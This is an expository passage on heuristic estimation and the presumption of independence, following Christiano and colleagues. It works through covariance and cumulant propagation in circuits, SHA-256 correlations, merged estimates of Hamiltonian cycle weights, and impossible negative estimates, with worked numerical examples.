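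### Circuits that add and multiply

Computing a separate joint probability for every pair of gates would be tedious. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to carry this information forward automatically in arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply real numbers instead of operating on bits. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. The task is to estimate the average output.

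Mean propagation is the counterpart of the all-independent algorithm. It adds the means at every addition and multiplies them at every multiplication. Adding means introduces no error, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Multiplying them can give a badly wrong estimate when the inputs are dependent. For example, a circuit can compute z² by multiplying z by itself, where z has mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation treats the two copies of z as independent and estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

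Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of the covariance of every pair of values in the circuit. When it reaches a new value k, computed from earlier values a and b, it applies these rules, in which j is any other earlier value:

| | k = a + b | k = a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of k | E[a] + E[b] | E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) |
| Cov(k, j) | Cov(a, j) + Cov(b, j) | Cov(a, j)E[b] + Cov(b, j)E[a] |
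| Variance of k | Var(a) + 2Cov(a, b) + Var(b) | Cov(a, b)² + 2Cov(a, b)E[a]E[b] + Var(a)Var(b) + Var(a)E[b]² + Var(b)E[a]² |

For z², the mean is now 0 × 0 + 1 = 1, as it should be.

The rules for sums and the rule for the mean of a product are exact if the means and covariances they use are correct. The other two rules for products need a new default. The covariance of a × b with j depends on how three quantities vary together, but the algorithm tracks only how they vary in pairs. It therefore treats the three as jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multidimensional bell curve. This is the maximum entropy guess when only means and covariances are known, and, as with the original default, a reasoner usually has no reason to expect an error in a particular direction.

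Repeated multiplication eventually breaks this default. The table compares the two methods on powers of z, where the circuit computes z⁴ as z² × z², z⁶ as z² × z⁴, and z⁸ as z⁴ × z⁴:

| Average of | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z⁶ | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| z⁸ | 0 | 25 | 105 |

The algorithm first goes wrong when it treats z² as following a bell curve. Very large values of z² are more common than on a bell curve with the same mean and variance, so the algorithm underestimates the variance of z⁴, computing 16 instead of 96. Its estimate for z⁸ is therefore 3² + 16 = 25 instead of 3² + 96 = 105. Tracking three-way and higher relationships with cumulants would reduce such errors but take more computing time.

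Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they published no figures. They also say it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry in ARC's contest for estimating the behavior of neural networks, combines a form of covariance propagation, weighted at 75 percent, with sampling, weighted at 25 percent.

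### Advice about which pairs to track

A circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs of gates. Covariance propagation computes a covariance for each pair, so its running time grows with the square of the number of gates. Most of those covariances may be close to zero. A faster version takes a list of pairs as advice, computes covariances only for those pairs, and uses zero for the rest. Its running time grows with the number of gates plus the length of the list. With ten listed pairs per gate, a million-gate circuit requires ten million covariances, one 50,000th of the full number.

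The advice only lists pairs, and the algorithm computes their covariances. No one has to prove that the unlisted pairs are unrelated. If Alice and Bob each supply a list, the algorithm merges the two and runs once, so repeating a pair or changing the order doesn't affect the result.

A useful list usually has to contain a whole chain of pairs. Take the product (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), whose true average is 1. Mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0. The two factors have a covariance of 1 because both contain z2. To compute this covariance, the algorithm starts with the variance of z2, uses that to find the covariance of 1 + z2 with z2, and uses that in turn to find the covariance of 1 + z2 with z1 + z2. If the list contains only the last pair, the algorithm takes the earlier covariances to be 0 and returns 0 again.

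The same rules work on the three-input logic circuit. For bits, AND is multiplication, x OR y is x + y − xy, and x XOR y is x + y − 2xy. Each input now has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. All three inputs feed both g1 and g2, so three chains of pairs contribute to the covariance of g1 and g2, one starting from each input. We can add them one at a time:

| Shared inputs that the list follows | Estimate of Cov(g1, g2) | Estimated chance of a 1 |
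|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30/64 |
| z1 | 3/64 | 24/64 |
| z1 and z3 | 6/64 | 18/64 |
| z1, z2 and z3 | 7/64 | 16/64 |

The chain for z1, for example, starts with the variance of z1, which is 1/4. From this we get, in turn, a covariance of 1/8 between z1 and (z1 OR z2), 3/32 between g1 and (z1 OR z2), and 3/64 between g1 and g2. If the list has room for only two chains, it should leave out the chain for z2, since that removes only 1/64 from the covariance of g1 and g2.

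The final estimate of 16/64 equals the true value of 2/8, partly by luck. With all three chains, the algorithm estimates the covariance of g1 with (z1 OR z2) as 8/64 instead of the true 6/64, so it overestimates the covariance of g1 and g2 by 1/64. The next step leaves out a three-way relationship that contributes another 1/64, and the two errors cancel.

Tracking covariances between pairs of values sometimes doesn't improve an estimate. Let u = z1 XOR z2, v = z2 XOR z3 and w = z1 XOR z3. Any two of these are independent, but u XOR v XOR w is always 0, so any two determine the third. Their pairwise covariances are all zero, so covariance propagation estimates that the XOR of all three is 1 half the time, even if it tracks every pair in the circuit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator could also accept advice to track particular XORs of many values, but somebody would still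 have to find out which XORs matter.

Najm avoided the question by sampling. His program fed random inputs to a circuit and counted how often each point was 1. If the true probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, 96 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, however the gates are correlated. On a workstation of the time, the program took a little over an hour to estimate the probabilities in a circuit of about 22,000 gates to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence. Shared inputs remained difficult for methods that calculate the probabilities instead of sampling. In *An Accurate Estimation Algorithm for Failure Probability of Logic Circuits*, Cai, He and colleagues (2022) still give shared inputs as the reason that a chip's probability of failure is hard to compute.

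Sampling is much less useful for tiny probabilities. It would take around 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one that does so with probability 2⁻⁵¹². If the output is an AND of 256 fair and apparently unrelated values, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ immediately. If someone then shows that two of those values are almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles.

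### SHA-256, a circuit built to have no useful correlations

The hash function SHA-256 is a far larger circuit whose gates share inputs throughout, yet the presumption of independence seems to describe its output very well. As specified in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the function keeps eight working words of 32 bits each and updates them in 64 steps, mixing in part of the message at each step. The steps use bitwise logic, rotations of the bits within a word, and addition that discards any carry beyond the 32nd bit.

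One of the logical operations, Ch (for "choose"), takes three bits and computes (x AND y) XOR ((NOT x) AND z). The result is y if x is 1 and z if x is 0, so for fair inputs it is 1 half the time. The gate-by-gate algorithm gives each AND a probability of 1/4 and the XOR a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is too low. The two ANDs share x and can never both be 1, but the algorithm assigns that case a probability of 1/16. For another operation, Maj, which returns the majority value of three bits, the algorithm gives 7/16, but the correct probability is again 1/2.

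These errors do not last, because SHA-256 then adds the results to other words. Suppose that a bit is 1 with probability p and we XOR it with an independent fair bit. The result is 1 with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p was. Similarly, adding an independent, uniformly random word to any word gives a uniformly random word. The small circuit has no such step, so its estimate of 3/8 stays wrong. If we XORed its output with a fourth input, both the estimate and the true probability would be 1/2.

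The designers had a practical reason to avoid correlations. NIST calls the function secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given output, or two messages that produce the same output (a collision). A correlation that changed the odds noticeably could help an attacker do either. Cryptographers have been looking for such correlations for years, so the default has much better support here than in a circuit that nobody has examined. There is still no proof, and ARC considers one out of reach for certain hash functions, as it does for the digits of π.

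If outputs behave like independent random strings, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, since that many outputs form about 2²⁵⁵ pairs and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Attackers have done better on versions with fewer steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 of the 64 steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps with an attack that would take about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, too many to carry out but far fewer than 2¹²⁸. For the harder task of finding a message with a given output, *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the record from 45 steps to 47.

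A collision attack shows that some carefully chosen pairs of messages have related outputs. It need not change an estimate that averages over all messages, such as the 63 percent chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Trying one input and seeing that its output is not all zeros changes that figure by about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that changed it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

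## Two arguments about one weighted graph

So far, a reasoner has started from one estimate and revised it after noticing correlations. Often, though, the reasoner has two separate arguments about the same quantity, each giving its own estimate, and has to combine them. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of the core difficulties in building a heuristic estimator, and they illustrate it with a problem about routes through a graph.

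### Three estimates of one total

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way links, called edges. In a weighted graph, every edge has a number called its weight, and a missing edge counts as an edge of weight 0. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The task is to estimate the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles. If every edge weight is 0 or 1, this total is the number of such cycles.

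With n vertices there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, since we can fix the starting vertex and put the others in any order. For 20 vertices that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. No fast algorithm is likely to give the exact total for every graph, because deciding whether a graph has any Hamiltonian cycle is already NP-hard.

Three vertices are enough to show how the estimates work. Suppose both edges out of vertex 1 have weight 4 and the other four edges have weight 1:

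| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Average out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| From 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| From 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Average in | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 (all edges) |

There are two cycles, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1. Each uses one heavy edge and two light ones, so each has weight 4, and the true total is 8.

The naive estimate uses only the average weight of all the edges, W, which is 2 here. If we draw n edges independently at random, the expected product of their weights is Wⁿ. Presuming that the product has nothing to do with whether the edges form a Hamiltonian cycle, we get

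S0 = (n − 1)! × Wⁿ = 2 × 2³ = 16.

This is twice the true value. Three edges drawn at random may include both heavy edges, or the same heavy edge more than once, and such draws contribute 74 percent of the average product. A cycle can't include both heavy edges or repeat one, because it leaves vertex 1 only once.

A better estimate takes into account that a Hamiltonian cycle has exactly one edge out of each vertex. Instead of drawing any n edges, we draw one outgoing edge from each vertex, so the expected product is the product of the outgoing averages:

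S_out = (n − 1)! × (product of the outgoing averages) = 2 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 8.

We could equally well draw one incoming edge for each vertex:

S_in = (n − 1)! × (product of the incoming averages) = 2 × 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

S_out is exact here, because any choice of one outgoing edge per vertex has weight 4, whether or not it forms a cycle. S_in is still too high, because although it rules out using the edge 1→2 twice, it allows 1→2 and 1→3 together, since they enter different vertices.

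Neither estimate is better in general. If we reversed every edge in the example, S_in would be exact and S_out would be 12.5. If some vertex has no incoming edges, S_in is 0, which is correct, but S_out may be large. When weights can be negative, the two estimates can have opposite signs.

For some graphs the naive estimate is already good. *Counting Hamilton cycles in sparse random directed graphs* studies graphs in which edges appear at random.

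That 2017 paper's main result is that as soon as every vertex has at least one edge in and one edge out, the number of Hamiltonian cycles is typically close to the S0 estimate, meaning that the average error per vertex shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. Before that point, S0 is positive but the true number is zero, as S_in or S_out would show.

### Multiplying the corrections

To merge the two arguments, we can treat each as a correction to S0. Looking at outgoing edges multiplies the estimate by S_out/S0, which is 8/16 = 0.5 in the example. Looking at incoming edges multiplies it by S_in/S0, or 12.5/16 = 0.78. If the two corrections are unrelated, both should apply:

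S_merged = S0 × (S_out/S0) × (S_in/S0) = S_in × S_out / S0.

This also uses the presumption of independence, here for two events. If no weight is negative, we can draw n edges one at a time, allowing repeats, with each edge's probability proportional to its weight. Let "Out" be the event that exactly one drawn edge leaves each vertex, and "In" the event that exactly one enters each vertex. Compared with a graph whose weights are all equal, uneven weights multiply the probability of Out by S_out/S0, the probability of In by S_in/S0, and the probability that the edges form a Hamiltonian cycle by the true total divided by S0. So if we knew this last factor, we could multiply it by S0 to get the total.

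A cycle requires both Out and In. The merged estimate relies on two presumptions. The first is that the weights multiply the probability of both happening by the product of the two separate factors. The second is that, once both have happened, the weights do not affect whether the edges form a single loop. With four vertices, nine choices of edges satisfy both conditions, of which six are Hamiltonian cycles and three are pairs of separate two-vertex loops. With three vertices, every choice that satisfies both conditions is a Hamiltonian cycle, so only the first presumption can cause an error.

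The formula printed in the 2022 paper has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which must be a mistake because S_in, S_out and S0 each contain that factor already. If every weight is 1, all three estimates equal (n − 1)!, which is the correct total, but the printed formula gives ((n − 1)!)². In 2024 Christiano and colleagues gave the corresponding formula for a closely related quantity, the permanent, without the extra factor. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of the products of all selections that take exactly one entry from each row and each column.

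Instead of multiplying the corrections, one can add the estimates with suitable weights. The 2024 paper derives the best such weights for permanents of tables whose entries are random and as often negative as positive. The resulting estimator can return a negative number for a table with no negative entries. One example is a table with an odd number of rows that contains a single 1 and is otherwise all zeros. The row and column estimates are both 0, and the estimate from the overall average is positive but has a negative weight, so the sum is negative. The true permanent is 0, which the multiplied version gives correctly. However, the paper identifies no natural collection of tables on which the multiplied version's errors average out to zero.

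Negative edge weights need an extra step, because a probability cannot be proportional to a negative number. Christiano and colleagues estimate separate totals for cycles with positive and negative products, then subtract the second from the first. If the two totals nearly cancel, a small relative error in either can produce a large relative error in the difference.

### One fact, counted twice

In the three-vertex example, the merged estimate is 12.5 × 8 / 16 = 6.25. That is 22 percent too low, although S_out on its own was exact.

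Both arguments rely on the fact that all the heavy edges leave vertex 1. S_out uses this directly. S_in falls below S0 because vertex 1 receives only light edges, and it receives only light edges because it is the source of all the heavy ones and has no edge to itself. S_in adds no information once we have used S_out, but the formula still applies the correction from S_in.

We can test this explanation by giving every vertex an edge to itself, with weight 4 at vertex 1 and weight 1 at the others. These loops cannot be part of a Hamiltonian cycle, so the total is still 8. They make the average incoming weight 2 at every vertex, so S_in equals S0 and the merged estimate is 16 × 8 / 16 = 8, which is exact.

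Merging an argument with itself is the extreme case of double counting. Applying the formula to S_out twice gives 8 × 8 / 16 = 4, which wrongly counts the repeated argument as new evidence.

### When one edge carries most of the weight

Christiano and colleagues report that the merged estimate beats both S_in and S_out on many kinds of random graph. But on some natural kinds it does much worse than even S0. This happens when the weights are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few edges are far heavier than the rest.

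Merging two correct estimates can give a very wrong one. In one three-vertex graph, the edge 1→2 has weight 100 and the other five edges have weight 1. Only one of the two cycles uses the heavy edge, so the total is 100 + 1 = 101. S_out and S_in both give exactly 101. But S0 is 10,719, so the merged estimate is 101 × 101 / 10,719, or about 0.95, which is about 106 times too small.

The reason is that the same edge can be drawn more than once. If we draw three edges with probability proportional to weight, each draw has a 95 percent chance of picking 1→2, and some edge repeats 99.5 percent of the time. A repeated edge leaves one vertex twice and enters another twice, which rules out both Out and In. Each event has a probability of only 0.2 percent, almost entirely because of repeats. But when Out happens, no edge has repeated, and In then happens a quarter of the time.

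The repair is to presume that Out and In are independent only given that no edge repeats. Call this event "Distinct". Since Out and In both require it, the probability of Out given Distinct is P(Out)/P(Distinct), and likewise for In. Therefore

P(Out and In) ≈ P(Distinct) × [P(Out)/P(Distinct)] × [P(In)/P(Distinct)] = P(Out) × P(In) / P(Distinct).

The 2022 paper derives this equation but then says to multiply the merged estimate by P(Distinct), when the equation requires dividing by it. The merged estimate is already exact when all weights are equal, even though some repeats still occur, so the correction should divide only by the change in P(Distinct) that the uneven weights cause.

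A convenient way to do this is to replace S0 with an estimate that never uses an edge twice. Let S_distinct be (n − 1)! times the average product over all sets of n different edges. The corrected estimate is S_in × S_out / S_distinct. The 2024 paper makes the same replacement for permanents and calls the new quantity the unique sum estimate.

| | Two edges of weight 4 | One edge of weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
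| S0 | 16 | 10,719 |
| S_out | 8 | 101 |
| S_in | 12.5 | 101 |
| Merged, S_in × S_out / S0 | 6.25 | 0.95 |
| S_distinct | 11.6 | 101 |
| Corrected, S_in × S_out / S_distinct | 8.62 | 101 |
| True total | 8 | 101 |

When one edge is very heavy, the correction removes the whole error. In the original example, it changes the estimate from 22 percent too low to 8 percent too high.

Christiano and colleagues say that P(Distinct) is not easy to compute exactly, and they estimate it with another presumption of independence. An edge with probability p on each draw appears at most once in n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. They multiply these probabilities over all edges. For the graph with two edges of weight 4, this gives 51 percent, while the true value is 40 percent. The events are not quite independent, because an edge that appears at most once leaves more draws for the others.

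An exact calculation of S_distinct is fast, because the number of multiplications grows only as about n³. If we multiply together a factor (1 + wt) for each edge of weight w, the coefficient of tⁿ is the sum, over all sets of n different edges, of the product of their weights. In the example, (1 + 4t)²(1 + t)⁴ has 116 as its coefficient of t³. There are 20 sets of three different edges, so S_distinct is 2 × 116/20 = 11.6.

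Christiano and colleagues find that the corrected estimate is typically much better than S_in or S_out, though they give no figures. But the correction can also make an estimate worse. In the graph with edges from each vertex to itself, it raises the merged estimate from exactly 8 to 9.74. The starting points and end points of the drawn edges are independent in that graph, so Out and In were already independent, and conditioning on Distinct makes them dependent.

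### Condition on the shared cause, then multiply

The repair is Tao's advanced heuristic in another setting. For events A and B that are related only through a third event C, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(C) P(A given C) P(B given C) + P(not C) P(A given not C) P(B given not C).

In the two-coin example, C was the event of drawing the heads-heavy coin, and both terms mattered. The second term is zero for repeated edges, because neither Out nor In can happen once an edge repeats.

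A much older use of the same merge shows that a shared cause can make the estimate too high or too low. Statisticians often need to count the tables of non-negative whole numbers with given row and column sums. In 1950 I. J. Good proposed what is now called the independence heuristic, which multiplies the number of tables with the right grand total by the fraction of them with the right row sums and the fraction with the right column sums. For a 2 × 2 table whose rows and columns must all sum to 1, there are ten tables with a total of 2. Four have the right row sums and four have the right column sums, so the estimate is 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6, while the true number is 2.

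The method can be very accurate. Barvinok (2007), in *Asymptotic estimates for the number of contingency tables*, gives a 4 × 4 example with a total of 592 and quite uneven row and column sums. There are about 1.226 × 10¹⁵ such tables, and the heuristic gives 1.211 × 10¹⁵, an error of 1.2 percent. But he also proved that if the row sums are not all equal and neither are the column sums, then copying every row and column k times and scaling the sums to match makes the heuristic undercount by a factor that grows exponentially in k².

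Lyu and Pak (2020), in *On the number of contingency tables and the independence heuristic*, found where the heuristic starts to fail for one family of tables. In these n × n tables, most rows and columns sum to n, and a small share sum to Bn. As long as B is at most 1 + √2 (about 2.41), the heuristic correctly gives the two largest terms in the logarithm of the count. Above that value it undercounts badly. Typical tables also change at this threshold. The cells where a large row crosses a large column stay moderate in size below it, but above it they grow without limit as n does. A single huge cell helps both its row and its column reach their large sums, so the two conditions are positively correlated.

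If cells can contain only 0 or 1, no cell can play this role. For such tables, *Asymptotic Enumeration of Binary Contingency Tables and Comparison with Independence Heuristic* (2020) found the opposite error. When the sums are uneven, the row and column conditions are negatively correlated, so the heuristic overcounts.

### Finding the overlap can be the hard part

Applying the rule requires identifying what two arguments share. This was easy for the graph once the failure was visible, but in general the overlap can be much harder to compute than the estimates.

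The 2024 paper shows this with the expected product of several quantities that jointly follow a bell curve with mean 0. For four quantities, the expected product is the sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing the four into pairs. Each term is the product of two covariances. As the number of quantities increases, the number of terms grows so fast that nobody can add them all, and an argument consists of adding up some of them.

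Suppose the three terms are a, b and c, and that Alice computes a + b while Bob computes b + c. Adding their results counts b twice. If the terms are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the best weighted sum is two thirds of Alice's result plus two thirds of Bob's. If the two results had no term in common, we should add them at full weight. The right weights therefore depend on how many terms the two arguments share.

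With many quantities, a compact argument can cover an exponentially large set of terms and still be quick to evaluate. The paper proves that counting the terms shared by two such arguments is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no fast method is known. Random sampling can estimate the overlap by drawing terms from Alice's set and checking how many are also in Bob's. But this method can need exponentially many samples when the two sets are almost identical, which is also when double counting is worst.

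## Unknown correlations and impossible estimates

A reasoner often knows how some pairs of quantities are correlated but has no direct information about other pairs. The presumption of independence seems to imply setting each unknown correlation to zero, and the faster version of covariance propagation does this for every pair missing from its list. These assumed zeros can contradict the known correlations, and the resulting estimate may then be impossible.

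### One missing covariance

Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Christiano and colleagues use these numbers to estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

With Cov(X, Z) = 0, the estimate is −1.2. A square is never negative, so its average can't be either.

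The error lies in treating an unlisted pair as an unrelated one. X and Z both follow Y closely, which is a good reason to expect them to follow each other. We can write X = 0.9Y + e and Z = 0.9Y + f, where e and f are the parts of X and Z that are uncorrelated with Y. Each part has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and

Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 + Cov(e, f).

Two quantities with variance 0.19 can't have a covariance beyond ±0.19, so Cov(X, Z) must lie between 0.62 and 1.

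| Cov(X, Z) | Average of (X − 2Y + Z)² | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | impossible |
| 0.62 | 0.04 | lowest possible |
| 0.81 | 0.42 | e and f uncorrelated |
| 1 | 0.80 | highest possible |

Nothing the reasoner knows connects e with f, so the presumption of independence does apply to them, and it gives 0.81. This is Tao's advanced heuristic again, with Y as the known source of the correlation. It is also the maximum entropy guess, which for any three such quantities is

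Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y).

Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right default. It comes from an actual probability distribution over X, Y and Z, so no polynomial in the three can have a negative expected square.

The same mistake can produce negative probabilities in a logic circuit. Suppose bits A, B and C each have a 50 percent chance of being 1, A and B agree 95 percent of the time, and B and C also agree 95 percent of the time. If we set the covariance of A and C to zero and ignore three-way relationships, we get a −10 percent chance that A and C are 1 while B is 0. If we instead presume that A and C are independent given B, we get 0.125 percent.

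Longer chains make the error worse. Suppose a chain of a hundred quantities, each with variance 1, has a covariance of 0.9 between neighbours. If the remaining covariances are set to zero, the sum of the quantities with alternating signs has an estimated variance of −78.2. The maximum entropy estimate of the covariance between two quantities k places apart is 0.9ᵏ, which gives the sum a variance of about 5.8.

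When the known pairs form a chain or any other tree, an algorithm can compute the maximum entropy estimate in time proportional to the number of quantities. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this could be extended to other patterns. Tracking every pair avoids the problem, but the running time then grows with the square of the number of gates. They consider that slowdown a problem too, though they expect it to concern some readers less. The same contradictions arise with relationships among larger groups, and they knew of no way to fix those without an exponential slowdown.

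### Cumulants

To say what "no further relationship" means for a larger group, we need a measure of what the group adds beyond its smaller subgroups. The joint cumulant, written κ, is such a measure. Its definition uses partitions, which are ways of dividing a set into groups:

E[X₁X₂...Xₙ] = the sum, over every partition of the n quantities, of the product of the cumulants of its groups.

One quantity has only one partition, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two quantities have two partitions, together or apart, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + E[X]E[Y], which makes κ(X, Y) the covariance. Three quantities have five partitions, and solving for the cumulant of all three gives

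κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The three XORs from the logic circuit, u = z1 XOR z2, v = z2 XOR z3 and w = z1 XOR z3, have zero pairwise covariances, but they are never all 1. So E[uvw] = 0, and the joint cumulant κ(u, v, w) = 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. Including this cumulant lowers the estimated probability that u XOR v XOR w is 1 from 1/2 to 0, which is correct.

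A cumulant can also include the same quantity more than once. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the covariance of X and X² is zero, but κ(X, X, X²) is 2/9, which shows a dependence that the covariance does not. For bounded quantities, X and Y are independent exactly when every cumulant that involves both of them and nothing else is zero.

Christiano and colleagues use this fact to generalise the presumption of independence. They say that X₁, ..., Xₙ have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant that involves all of them and no other variables is zero. A reasoner assumes this until someone points out an interaction. For two quantities, this is the original presumption of independence. The Gaussian assumption in covariance propagation is another special case, because every cumulant of order three or higher is zero for jointly Gaussian quantities.

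### Carrying cumulants through a circuit

Cumulant propagation applies this default to a circuit that adds and multiplies, starting from independent standard normal inputs. It goes through the gates in order and computes the cumulants that involve each new value. In these rules, R stands for any list of other values in the cumulant:

- **Constant c.** κ(c) = c, and any cumulant that combines c with something else is 0.
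- **Input z.** κ(z, z) = 1, and every other cumulant of the inputs is 0.
- **Sum.** κ(a + b, R) = κ(a, R) + κ(b, R).
- **Product.** κ(ab, R) = κ(a, b, R) plus the sum of κ(a, S) × κ(b, T) over every way of dividing R into two lists S and T, either of which may be empty.

In the 2022 paper's pseudocode, the last rule gives the mean of ab as Cov(a, b) + E[a]E[a]. This must be a slip for Cov(a, b) + E[a]E[b].

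All four rules are exact if the cumulants they use are correct. Errors come from the product rule, because κ(a, b, R) has one more entry than the cumulant being computed. At some point the algorithm needs a cumulant it isn't tracking, and it uses zero instead.

Covariance propagation estimated the average of z⁶ as 7, but the true value is 15. The missing 8 is κ(z², z², z²), the third cumulant of z². To find it, the algorithm first computes κ(z², z, z) = 2, then κ(z², z², z, z) = 8, and then κ(z², z², z²) = 8. As with covariances, the advice has to list the whole chain, which here includes a fourth-order cumulant needed to compute the third-order one.

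A circuit with a thousand gates has about 500,000 cumulants of order two, 167 million of order three and 42 billion of order four. Advice about which ones to track therefore matters much more than it did for covariances. Christiano and colleagues report that tracking higher cumulants took more computing but kept improving their estimates, though they published no experiments. ARC later refined the method for wide neural networks.

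According to the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation meets all of the paper's six requirements except respect for proofs. It can estimate that the average of a square is negative, even when given a proof that squares are never negative.

### A sixth cumulant that cannot be zero

Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0, and that nobody has computed the sixth. By default it is 0. The partition formula then gives

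E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103

E[X⁶] = 0 + 15 × 100 + 15 = 1,515.

The 3 counts the ways of dividing four copies of X into pairs. In the second line, the first 15 counts the ways of choosing a pair out of six copies, and the second counts the ways of dividing all six into pairs. From these two averages,

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 × 1 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

Christiano and colleagues print −8,485 because they used 100 for E[X⁴], but their own cumulants give 103. The correction makes the estimate slightly more negative and doesn't affect their point.

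The true sixth cumulant can't be near zero. E[X⁶] × E[X²] is always at least E[X⁴]², so E[X⁶] is at least 103² = 10,609, and the sixth cumulant is at least 9,094. This minimum is possible because a quantity that equals √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and 0 otherwise, has exactly these cumulants.

Maximum entropy resolved the three-variable case, but it gives no answer here. Without the condition on the fourth cumulant, the maximum-entropy distribution with variance 1 is a bell curve, whose fourth cumulant is 0. We can raise that cumulant to about 100 while barely changing the bell curve. Let X follow the curve except for one time in a million, when it is close to 100 or −100. These rare values add 10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ = 100 to E[X⁴] and a million to E[X⁶], but only 0.01 to the variance.

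A rarer and more distant exception disturbs the bell curve even less. If X is close to ±1,000 once in ten billion times, the fourth cumulant is still about 100, but E[X⁶] grows to about 100 million. Making the exception still rarer and more distant always gives a distribution with higher entropy, so no distribution has the maximum, and the sixth cumulant grows without limit as the entropy increases. The paper's formula for these distributions has the same error, with 97 where 100 belongs. Christiano and colleagues don't think a workable algorithm can be based on an infinite sixth cumulant.

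In a related case, a reasoner knows how any five of six quantities behave together, but not the cumulant of all six. The maximum entropy distribution then gives an estimate of their expected product, but in 2022 the three authors knew no fast way even to approximate that estimate.

### Clipping and ignoring

Replacing every impossible negative estimate with zero violates the requirement of linearity in the three-variable example. The square is the sum of six terms, whose separate estimates are 1, 4, 1, −3.6, −3.6 and 0. These add up to −1.2, so an estimator that changes the square's estimate to 0 but keeps the terms' estimates the same gives two different values for the same quantity.

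Changing one of the terms to match doesn't help much. Raising Cov(X, Z) to 0.6 makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² exactly 0, but the average of (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is then −0.04. The 0 is also impossible, since the known covariances require the first average to be at least 0.04.

Christiano and colleagues also object that clipping discards the information used to make the estimate. Their example is a sum that must be positive, but whose terms computed so far add up to a negative number. Reporting 0 amounts to assuming that the remaining terms exactly cancel the computed ones, and there is no reason to expect that.

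Such sums arise with permanents. If each entry of a table is the inner product of two vectors from a single list, the permanent is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. One such table has three rows and three columns, with 1 in each diagonal position and −1/2 everywhere else. Its permanent is the sum of six products and equals 1.5. The two products that avoid the diagonal are each −1/8, so an estimator given only those two would output −1/4.

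Another repair is to ignore correlations that lead to impossible estimates. If the reasoner dropped both covariances of 0.9, the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² would be 6, which is positive but more than seven times the highest possible value. Christiano and colleagues give a case with four quantities A, B, C and D, all with mean 0, where Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. Ignoring the covariances gives an estimate of 0 for E[ABCD], while including them gives 1. They regard the two covariances as strong evidence about the product, and see no obvious place to stop once a reasoner starts discarding such evidence. They want an estimator that uses the evidence and never gives a negative estimate for a square. Finding one was their main research priority on the subject in 2022.

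### Respecting proofs

In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman, one of the three authors, started instead with the requirements of linearity and respect for proofs and looked for an estimator that met both. He worked with boolean circuits on random inputs, where the goal is again to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1.

For such a circuit, linearity means the estimate must equal the average of the two estimates made with any one input fixed at 0 and then at 1. Respect for proofs applies to any proof of a linear inequality between the probabilities that circuits output 1, such as "this circuit outputs 1 at most half the time" or "these two circuits output 1 equally often".

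Neyman found a fast algorithm that meets both requirements. It collects every inequality that the supplied proofs establish and adds the equations that follow from fixing inputs. It then uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy all of them. Finally, it extends these estimates to circuits that no proof mentions by fitting a simple model of a circuit's output on each input and averaging that model over the inputs.

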